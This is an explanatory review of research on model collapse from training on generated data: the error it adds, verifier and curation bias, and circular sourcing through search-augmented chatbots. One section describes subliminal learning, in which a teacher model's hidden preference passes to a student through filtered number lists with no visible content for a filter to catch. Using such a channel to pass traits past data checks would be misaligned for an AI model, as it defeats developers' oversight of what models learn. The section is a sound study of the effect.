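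When the generated share of the pool, g, is below one half, generated samples raise the squared error by only a constant factor compared with an all-real pool of the same size. Turgeman and Tirer's recursion implies that this factor approaches 1/(1 − 2g), so a generated share of a quarter eventually doubles the error. Above one half, the factor grows with the size of the pool, N. With 90 percent generated data, the squared error falls as N^(−0.2), where the exponent is twice the real share of 0.1. Halving the error then takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much if all the data were real. At 99 percent, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much.

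The squared error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that started with 20 real samples and added batches of 10 that were 90 percent generated, the error rose by 25 percent before it began to fall. When the pool reached a million samples, about 100,000 of them were real, but it estimated the mean only about as well as 100 real samples alone would have.

When no new real data arrives, the expected squared error levels off between one and two times its starting value. Turgeman and Tirer count this as collapse because the estimate never reaches the true value, but it is not collapse under Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition.

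Web text is not Gaussian, so these formulas can't give a safe percentage for it. Visokay and colleagues attribute 24 percent of crawlable pages at least partly to models, which is well below one half. But the relevant share is that among newly collected pages, which could be higher.

### The CIFAR-10 test

Turgeman and Tirer also tried this on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They began with 5,000 real images and added 5,000 more in each of eight further rounds, of which 0, 25, 75 or 100 percent were generated. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. The initial model scored 33.8.

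| Generated share of each new batch | Final distance | Distance using only the real images in the final pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Every run that received new real images improved on the initial model, and the run without them got worse. The more generated data a run used, the worse its model was. In the 75 percent run, deleting the generated images would have roughly halved the distance.

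The 75 percent run also departed from the theory, which predicts slow but continued improvement. It improved to about 27 by the time the pool held 15,000 images, then stopped. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training procedure or small model may be the cause. Unlike the other runs, from the fourth round on this one also continued from the previous model at a lower learning rate instead of starting from scratch. The experiment used a single random seed, so it is much better evidence for the general ordering than for any particular rate.

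### A training loss that needs no labels

Turgeman and Tirer's results suggest that identifying generated samples is very valuable once they are the majority. Some researchers have tried to avoid having to identify them by changing the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. *ForTIFAI* (2025) starts from the idea that models are overconfident about text that models wrote. The usual loss, cross-entropy, counts every token and penalises the model more heavily the lower the probability it gave that token. The modified version ignores tokens that the model already gives a very high probability. Highly predictable text, which includes a lot of model output, then has less influence on the next model, and nobody has to label which text is generated.

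The modified loss delayed collapse in the paper's experiments, but it can't supply information about the world that the pool lacks. It keeps unlikely tokens whether they belong to rare facts or to errors, so it seems better suited to slowing the loss of diversity than to correcting mistakes.

### One real data point per round

A King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (May 2026), said that as little as one data point from the outside world could prevent model collapse "in all cases". The paper behind it, published that year in *Physical Review Letters*, makes a more careful claim. Its 2025 version, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families under replacement, where old data does not accumulate. Each round fits a model to M samples from the previous model plus m samples from outside, so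 the "one data point" means one in every round.

With m = 0 and maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, the loop collapses. A model of a coin, for example, ends up producing only heads or only tails. With m = 1, many models instead settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation. For large M, the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters θ is proportional to

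exp(−2m · D(q‖θ))

where D(q‖θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the outside source q. Surprisingly, M doesn't appear in the formula. With more generated samples, the outside point has less pull in each round, in proportion to 1/M, but the sampling noise that it has to counteract has a variance that also shrinks in proportion to 1/M. A larger M slows both down equally and leaves the balance between them unchanged.

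Although one real point per round preserves the model's variety, the formula shows that it does little to locate the centre of the distribution. For a Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, the model's mean keeps wandering around the true mean with a standard deviation of σ/√(2m), or 0.71σ when m = 1. Averaging two real readings would give the same accuracy. The model does no better after a million rounds and a million real points, because each round discards what the earlier ones contributed.

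Rare events fare worse. Jangjoo and colleagues analyze the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of storms in a month. With one outside data point per round, the model's estimated rate follows a gamma distribution. If the true rate is one storm in ten months, the estimate falls below one in a hundred months about half the time. The loop can always recover, so by the paper's definition it hasn't collapsed, but much of the time the model would put the rate of storms close to zero.

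Jangjoo and colleagues state that the effect of outside data depends on the details of the model. They also consider regularisation, which adds a preference for certain parameter values during training. Regularisation prevents collapse in a model of interacting magnetic spins, but the preference they chose doesn't prevent it in the Poisson case. They acknowledge that large neural networks, which have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, operate in a very different regime. The press release mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but the group has yet to test large ones.

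### Where keeping all the data fails

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that accumulation with maximum likelihood can fail even when the original real data stays in the pool, but that the error is limited under certain conditions. These conditions are that the probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters and that every direction in parameter space has a measurable effect on the output. A loop with n samples per round then stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the true parameters, even if the real share of the pool goes to zero. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds T, provided that n grows at least as fast as a certain power of log T.

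The negative result uses distributions that violate the smoothness condition. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The models can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a very narrow spike. A parameter α controls how much probability lies between 2 and 3, and the spike becomes much narrower and taller as α increases.

The first fit is excellent. The largest of n real values falls slightly short of 1, so the best-fitting model has an α of about 1/(2n). When this model generates n samples, at least one has roughly a one in five chance of landing between 2 and 3. If that happens, the next fit can move the spike onto that sample and raise α. The spike is so tall that this improves the total likelihood even though it makes the largest real values less probable. A single generated sample can therefore make the second model badly wrong, even with all the real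 data still in the training set.

This construction depends on n. Barzilai and Shamir also build a single family of distributions that eventually fails for every n, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as log log n. They call both constructions artificial and doubt that a failure like this could occur without such extreme sensitivity to the parameters. They also argue that neural networks approximately satisfy most of their assumptions. That seems less certain for very large networks, in which many parameter settings can produce nearly the same output. Still, the examples refute the general claim that accumulation prevents collapse whenever the model can learn the distribution from real data.

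A more ordinary failure can occur before anyone fits the final model. With thousands of possible inputs, analysts often begin by keeping only those that correlate most strongly with the outcome. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this step on outcomes supplied by models. They took a dataset on the production of riboflavin, a vitamin, with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity, and let a model relabel it over successive generations. The selected genes drifted from those that would have been selected using the real labels. A final model trained on real labels then performed worse, because the useful genes had already been dropped.

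Accumulation helps here only if the relevant inputs still rank above the irrelevant ones when the pooled labels are used to rank them. If correlations between inputs have already reversed the ranking, a larger sample only reproduces the wrong order more reliably. The regression results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't cover this case, because their models use every input in every generation.

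### Whether a small generated share matters

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the most pessimistic claim about mixing real and generated data. It argues that generated data can cause collapse even when it makes up only 1 percent of the training set, where collapse means that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. The claim applies to a single round of training, not to repeated rounds in which models learn from earlier models' output.

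Their basic setting is linear regression on a mixture. Real examples follow the true weights w*, and generated ones follow slightly different weights w* + δ. A model trained on a mixture with generated share g can't tell the two apart, so with unlimited data it converges to the blend w* + gδ. When the inputs are standard Gaussian variables, its squared error then approaches

g²‖δ‖²

and no amount of further data will reduce it unless g or δ goes to zero. Giving the generated examples less weight lowers this floor, but removes it only if their weight also goes to zero.

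The floor can be very low. Suppose that the generator's squared error ‖δ‖² is 1, the model has 1,000 inputs, and the noise has variance 1. With 1 percent generated data, the floor is 0.0001. Sampling error is about 1,000/n for n examples, so it exceeds the floor until n reaches 10 million. With 10 percent generated data, the floor is 0.01, and sampling error falls below it after 100,000 examples. *Strong Model Collapse* warns in its introduction that even small quantities of synthetic data can make a model produce gibberish, but that does not follow from this formula.

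Dohmatob and colleagues find that the damage is generally greater for larger models when the generated data is far from the truth. Their theory predicts that this pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Their experiments on small language models and image classifiers agree with the theory.

This conflicts less with Turgeman and Tirer's result than it seems. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the generator stays equally wrong however much data the student collects. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the generator is the latest fitted model, so its samples become more accurate as the pool does, and δ shrinks to zero along with the error. Which case fits better depends on where the generated data comes from. A developer who collects pages written by older and weaker models is closer to the first case, and those pages may eventually limit the new model's accuracy. If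 such pages are a small share of the data, the developer would probably need a very large dataset before noticing the effect.

### Rephrased text in pre-training

Developers who deliberately generate pre-training text often start from real documents, as DatologyAI did when it rephrased trillions of tokens of web text. Unlike text a model writes freely, each rephrased page has its own source, so its content varies with the real documents, and the distance δ from the original data may be small.

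*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares mixtures of generated text and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its main analysis used mixtures with 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent generated text. It then tested finer steps to find the share that gave the lowest loss on evaluation text for several model sizes and amounts of training data.

For web text rephrased in a high-quality style, the best share of the training data was consistently about 30 percent. For text rephrased as questions and answers, it was about 50 percent in the smaller runs and moved toward 30 percent in the larger ones. Textbook-style text did worst, with a best share that was often below 5 percent in the smaller runs. That share rose with scale but generally stayed below the shares for rephrased text.

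A substantial amount of rephrased text did better than none. This need not contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, which assumes that the real data comes from exactly the distribution on which the model will be tested. Raw web pages are full of menus, fragments and advertising, so a cleaned-up version may be closer to the evaluation text than the original was. Rephrasing can also make information easier for a model with limited computation to use. The best share of rephrased text stayed well below 100 percent, which suggests that the unaltered pages still contributed something that the rephrased ones had lost.

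*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reviews several well-known successes with synthetic data and finds that generated text typically made up less than 20 percent of the training mixture. Those projects also checked the generated text and kept a lot of outside data. Some developers have since used a higher proportion of generated text. For example, it probably made up well over a fifth of the corpus shared by four of the K2 Team's models, judging by the team's token counts.

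The search for the best mixture tested one round of generation and ranked mixtures by average loss. If the rephrasing model drops a date or changes a dosage in one page out of a thousand, the average loss will hardly change. A later model trained on the altered page cannot recover the original detail unless the source document is also in its training data.

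## Filtering generated data, and what passes through the filter

Developers who train on generated data usually produce more than they need, train the next model on what a verifier accepts, and often repeat the cycle with the new model. The verifier's judgments can add information the generator lacked, so a model can improve by training on a selection of its own output. But the verifier's mistakes also shape the training data, and over enough rounds they can determine what the model ends up learning.

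### Where a biased verifier leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this loop for linear regression, where a model has to learn the true weights θ* from examples that pair inputs x with a number y. They describe the verifier's knowledge as a ball of radius r around a centre c. The true weights lie somewhere inside the ball, and their distance from the centre is the verifier's bias. The verifier accepts an example if

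|y − x·c| ≤ r‖x‖ + s

The filter predicts y using the weights at its centre and accepts any example whose y is close enough to the prediction. A smaller radius makes the filter stricter, and the constant s allows for ordinary noise in y. The loop reveals only which examples passed, not the centre or the radius.

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a model is estimating a single number whose true value is 1.0. The model is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean equal to its current estimate. The verifier accepts values between 0.2 and 2.2, an interval centred on 1.2. In each round, the model generates a large batch of values, the verifier discards those outside the interval, and the average of the rest becomes the new estimate.

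A model that starts at 2.0 generates many values above 2.2 and few below 0.2, so the verifier removes mostly high values, and the average of the rest is about 1.43. The next two rounds give 1.27 and 1.22, and the estimate settles at 1.2, which reduces the error from 1.0 to 0.2.

A model that starts at 1.1 is nearly right, but its estimate is slightly below the middle of the interval, so the verifier discards more of its low values than its high ones. The estimate rises to 1.17, then 1.19, and also settles at 1.2, which doubles the error from 0.1 to 0.2.

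A short trial can mislead. If a model starts at 0.5, one round brings it almost exactly to the true value of 1.0, but further rounds carry it to 1.14, 1.18 and finally 1.2. A developer who measured after the first round would conclude that the filter was highly effective and might well run it again.

In this example, each round leaves about 29 percent of the distance between the estimate and the verifier's centre. That figure is the variance of a standard Gaussian after the verifier removes everything more than 1 from the mean. With a less strict verifier, whose interval is twice as wide, 77 percent of the distance would remain after each round, so the estimate would approach 1.2 more slowly but still end there.

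The same numbers show what one round of filtering gains and costs. If the first estimate is the average of n real readings, its expected squared error is 1/n. One round with a very large batch keeps 0.29 of that chance error and adds 71 percent of the verifier's bias of 0.2, so the expected squared error becomes roughly

0.085/n + 0.020

One round of filtering removes over nine tenths of the squared chance error but adds a constant error that more generated data can't reduce. The round therefore improves the estimate only if n, the number of real readings, is below about 45. After many rounds, the chance error is gone and the squared error is 0.04, which is lower than the original estimate's squared error only if n is below 25. With 30 real readings, one round would improve the estimate, but many rounds would make it worse.

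Yi and colleagues prove the general version for regression with d weights. If nⱼ is the number of accepted examples in each direction in round j, there is a constant ρ below 1 such that

E[‖θₖ − c‖²] ≤ ρ²ᵏ E[‖θ₀ − c‖²] + dσ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ

The sum runs over the k rounds from j = 0 to k − 1. The first term shrinks as the starting weights lose their influence, and with them whatever the model learned from the original real data. The second term is sampling noise. If the batches keep growing, the noise goes to zero and the weights converge to c. With batches of constant size, the weights keep moving around near c. Without a verifier, nothing would pull the weights toward any point, so larger batches could limit the drift but never improve the model.

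This loop trains only on the latest accepted batch. Keeping real data in every round would also pull the model back toward the truth, so the theorem describes the case where the verifier has the most influence.

The proof also needs a verifier that rejects both values that are too high and values that are too low. In the one-number version, a verifier that only rejects values for being too high has no centre, and Yi and colleagues show that the estimate then falls without bound. One-sided checks are easy to write by accident, for example a rule that rejects answers for being too long but never for being too short.

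### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the loop on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The verifier was a separate network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10 percent of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. Selecting separately for each digit prevented the easier digits from crowding out the others.

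The best run reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17 (lower is better), while the same kind of model trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Retraining without the filter led to severe degradation.

In Yi and colleagues' experiments, a generator that started from 500 real images came close to one trained on 60,000, but only because the strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 and its verdicts passed information from them to the generator. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator plateaued early or got worse. When the generator started from the full 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve the generator, since the verdicts added no new information.

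The images kept getting sharper, but the same kind of model eventually got worse on the negative evidence lower bound, which measures how poorly a model accounts for held-out real images. In 50-round runs, this measure improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were harder to generate. A filter that checks one image at a time cannot detect that a rare way of writing a 7 has disappeared from the set.

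In their language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on 12.5 percent of the training set of XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model then summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5 percent of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones, measured by the ROUGE-1 score. The model's score on test articles rose over the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

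This is a favourable test. The verifier had a human summary for every training article, which a developer short of data wouldn't have, and the experiment used the same score to select the summaries and to grade the model. The result shows that a language model can absorb a verifier's knowledge through selection alone, but the experiment doesn't cover the more common case of a biased verifier.

### How much error a filter can tolerate

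A verifier can be useful without being very accurate. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a generator that labels examples and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Of everything generated, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and kept, and a share pψ is wrong and kept. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones when

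p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a two-class problem with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the filtered labels becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below a threshold and gets everything wrong if it is above. The threshold is the error rate at which the filter keeps as many wrong labels as correct ones. Without a filter, it is 50 percent. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of the correct labels and 30 percent of the wrong ones raises it to 75 percent, so filtered labels from a generator that is wrong 70 percent of the time could still train a perfect classifier.

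The switch is abrupt because, with unlimited data, even a slight majority determines the result. Yi and colleagues object that the analysis treats the generator's errors as random noise added to the labels. But language models often repeat the same mistake on similar questions, and a majority of correct answers elsewhere in the dataset may not fix it.

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a harder task. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (a standard calculation in linear algebra). It answered 20.2 percent of problems correctly to within 1 percent. The model could often produce a correct answer without being able to pick it out. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was correct 60.4 percent of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was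 correct only 19.2 percent of the time.

New models trained on the generator's unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues then made the verifier let some wrong answers through at random. The new models did better than the generator once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers.

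Feng and colleagues take this as support for the theorem, although the generator was wrong about 80 percent of the time and the theorem would put the threshold near 0.80. Beating the generator is easier than reaching perfect accuracy, and wrong eigenvalues probably differ from one another while the correct ones agree. Both would make the filter's errors less harmful in practice than in the two-class theory.

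### What different verifiers add

Running a program produces an observation that doesn't depend on the generator's confidence in its code. A proof checker is also independent of the generator, because it applies fixed logical rules to every step. Both have a ψ close to zero for the errors they cover, but other errors can still get through. A program can pass every test and fail on an input that nobody tried, and a proof checker can certify a formal statement that differs from the claim its author meant to prove. Over many rounds of selection, a model may therefore become good at passing the tests without becoming equally good at the task.

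A stronger model is not necessarily a good verifier, even though it can pass on knowledge from data the generator never saw. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with summaries, and had it summarise all of them. They then used several methods to choose which of its summaries to train on. The newer Llama-3 wrote better summaries by the ROUGE-1 score, but using it to select summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Training on summaries selected by Llama-2 itself produced a model better than the original generator.

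Both models selected summaries by perplexity, keeping the ones they could best predict. Llama-3's perplexity on a summary is a poor guide to the summary's accuracy, so this is a weak test of what a stronger model could do if asked to check each summary against its article. It does show that a model can be better at a task without being better at selecting training data.

When self-selection succeeded, the articles supplied the new information. The selected summaries covered articles outside the generator's original training set, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the model favoured pairs that were easy to learn from. Self-selection brought no improvement in the eigenvalue task, where the model had to choose between several answers to the same question. A model that judges its own answers without outside material adds no information about the world to the loop, and its judgments can go badly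 wrong, as they did when Li and colleagues retrained a judge on its own verdicts.

A judge model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its value as a filter if the judge shares errors with the model it judges. Suppose a generator is wrong on 20 percent of questions, and a judge misjudges 10 percent of the answers. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the generator's, it keeps 90 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, so about 2.7 percent of the kept answers are wrong. But if the judge's only mistakes are accepting wrong answers because it shares the generator's errors, it keeps every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, but 11 percent of the kept answers are wrong, and a second check by the same judge would miss them too.

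Models that learned from similar web pages, or from each other's output, can easily share false beliefs. The Llama experiment gives only indirect evidence of how often this happens, because Feng and colleagues measured how well each verifier separated good summaries from bad ones but did not count the mistakes that two models shared. A developer can estimate the damage for a particular generator and judge by having people check a few hundred answers and counting how many wrong ones the judge accepted. This gives ψ directly and lets the developer calculate p*. In all of Feng and colleagues' experiments, p* predicted the ranking of the verifiers before any retraining.

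### Selecting what people like

People can check generated data against their own experience, but often they only choose what they like. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and users can enlarge their favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when later models train on data chosen this way.

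In their model, a person sees K samples and picks sample x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like it. The next model trains on the picks. If K is very large and the new model fits the picks perfectly, the distribution after t rounds is proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

where p₀ is the original model's distribution. Every round multiplies the odds in favour of a better-liked sample by the same factor again. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of tuning a model to human ratings. That method includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and repeated selection is equivalent to weakening the penalty with every round.

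For any K of at least 2, the average reward provably rises to its maximum while its variance falls to zero. The gain in each round is at least proportional to the variance of e^r among the current samples, where r is the reward, so the process stops only when everything the model produces is equally well liked and whatever people liked slightly less has disappeared.

Even mild preferences have this effect. Suppose a model produces equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, people choose between two images at a time, and they pick the portrait in 60 percent of mixed pairs. If each new model is trained on the chosen images, portraits make up 55 percent of the next model's output, 89 percent after ten rounds and nearly 99 percent after twenty. No one decided that there should be fewer landscapes, and the remaining ones may be as good as before.

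Ferbach and colleagues tried this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and a simulated chooser selected 2,500 of them. When the reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to "airplane", the output collapsed to airplanes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a similar drift toward the most preferred class.

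Another reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This rule doesn't favour any kind of object, but the classes still became steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some of them than others. Developers often filter by a quality or confidence score, so this version is probably closer to ordinary practice than the airplane test.

When real images made up two thirds of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a bound on how far such a mixture can move from the real distribution. The bound applies when the selected generated samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of samples each one is chosen from. In Midjourney, where the choice is among four images, they must make up less than a quarter.

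The results of filtering also depend on who does the choosing. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of another image dataset, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which warns that its raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A reward model trained on these ratings then helped select images for the larger LAION-Aesthetics datasets, so the tastes of a small group influenced a second collection as well.

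### A preference hidden in numbers

All of these filters act on something that a person or a program can see in the data, such as a wrong answer or an unrealistic image. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can acquire a preference from a teacher's output even when the output has no apparent connection with the preference, which leaves nothing in the content for a filter to reject.

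In its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, the teacher model is told that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. A user then asks it to continue a list of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student, usually a copy of the same underlying model, is fine-tuned on the remaining lists and never sees the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

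Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it appeared for only a few of the animals they tried. Checking the content of the lists more carefully wouldn't help, because they contain no false statements and don't mention animals. The numbers still carry information about the teacher, which the student can pick up.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from parameters θ₀, and the teacher has moved a small distance to θ₀ + εΔ. For some input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by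 about

ηε JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step points in the same direction as the teacher's own change, one takes the product of the two:

Δ · (ηε JᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖²

This is a square times positive constants, so it is never negative, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it where it was. If the teacher acquired its preference for cats through a small training step, the student's step also strengthens that preference or leaves it unchanged. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the product could have either sign.

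The theorem covers small changes to parameters, whereas the teacher in the number experiment only received a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that narrows this gap. Prompting a model has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction. The paper also cites a finding that the transfer depends on a few positions in the lists, where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the transfer. A developer could use this remedy only if they knew which preferences to compare.

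### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes largely from the way researchers fine-tune the student. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W₀. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r limits how complex a change the student can learn. LoRA needs much less computing power than full fine-tuning and is very common.

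Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 filtered number lists per dataset, usually repeating each experiment with six sets of lists. They then measured how often the student named the teacher's animal in response to 50 questions, with 100 answers to each. These are the percentages for several ranks:

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
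|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The effect peaked at a middle rank that differed between animals, and it was nearly or entirely gone at rank 512. It also disappeared with full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open models, which helps explain why they found the effect for so few animals. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed almost none for the three animals tested.

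The student's system prompt mattered just as much. The rank-128 eagle student named eagles in 71.9 percent of its answers when tested with the default prompt from its training, which introduces the model as Qwen. The figure was 7.9 percent with no system prompt and 11.7 percent with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT prompt for both training and testing, a wolf student reached 97.9 percent, but no cat student exceeded 1.3 percent.

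Switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Training had apparently tied the student's preference to that word, which appeared in every training example, instead of changing its preferences in general.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this makes subliminal learning an unstable channel. Their measurements support that, but the conditions they identify are common. A company that fine-tunes a model with LoRA will often deploy it with the same default system prompt it used in training. Nief and colleagues also cannot say whether the explanation applies to OpenAI's models, where the effect was strongest, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

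*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes the earlier claim that LoRA is necessary. It studied base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, and found that the effect occurs without LoRA or adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter during training. It also found transfer between models that did not share initial weights, training corpus, size or architecture. In one of its two settings, though, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which reveal far more about the teacher than sampled text does.

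*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues instead that teacher and student must share their starting weights, because otherwise the same internal structures would not link a preference to the same pattern of numbers in both models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that transfer is most consistent between models derived from the same original, but can also occur between different models when the questions put to the teacher cover a wide range of subjects.

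The theorem is compatible with either view, since it shows that a shared starting point is enough under certain conditions but doesn't show that one is required. If the results on base models hold up, "artifact" is too strong a word. The effect would be general, but its strength would depend heavily on details of the training.

Students can acquire more than harmless animal preferences this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on unrelated data from a teacher good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy at the task to 59.8 percent. Adding the best fixed vector to the model's activations raised it only from 27.3 to 48.8 percent, so the student had learned something more complex than a general tendency. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes became more likely to name a colour related to the teacher's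 favourite. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known quirks could therefore miss a related one.

Ordinary processing may remove some of this signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroyed it. For text, a developer could have an unrelated model rewrite the teacher's output before training on it. That model would add its own errors and preferences, and would leave in any factual mistakes it didn't recognise.

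## Machine-written claims that return as sources

These filters act before training, but a false claim can also get back into a model's answers without training, because many chatbots search the web and build their answers from what they find. The information scientist Daniel Griffin accidentally caused this when he posted two false chatbot answers about Claude Shannon on his blog as examples of misinformation. According to TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, he added a disclaimer that the answers were untrue, but Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard still presented them as fact.

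Every step in this case is known. A model produced the claim, a person published it, a search tool retrieved the page, and another model repeated it. Someone who then checked the claim would find a web page and several chatbots that agreed, all repeating a single model's mistake.

### How much a copy is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

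Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. A source then reports it, and that source is four times as likely to report such a claim when it is true as when it is false. The odds become 1 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.50.

Two more pages then repeat the claim. A reader who takes all three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 4 again for each new page, which raises them from even to 16 to 1 and the probability from 0.50 to 0.94. But if the two pages copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability should stay at 0.50. The reader would expect about six in a hundred such claims to be false, when about fifty are.

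Many repetitions fall somewhere between a copy and an independent check. Suppose the first source reports 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. Each later page copies it with probability c, and otherwise investigates afresh with the same reliability. One later page that repeats the claim then multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

| Chance that a later page is a copy | Factor per later page | Probability after two later pages |
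|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Even when half of all repetitions are honest checks, most of the apparent corroboration disappears unless the reader can tell which half.

### Data incest

Engineers who combine readings from many sensors faced this problem long before chatbots. When one station's reading reaches another by two routes, the receiving station may count it twice, an error the engineers call data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), by Vikram Krishnamurthy and his co-authors, applies the idea to social learning, in which people form opinions partly from what others report. The paper attributes the double counting to people not knowing who has been listening to whom, and identifies overconfidence as the result.

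*Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) uses restaurant reviews as an example. A diner posts a review, other people read it and then post their own, and the diner later checks the site again. Part of what now looks like other people's judgment is the diner's own first opinion. In an experiment with pairs of people, *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) found patterns of communication that could cause this kind of double counting, called data incest, in 79 percent of cases. The participants had not recorded their private impressions, so the experiment couldn't establish whether the double counting changed anyone's decision.

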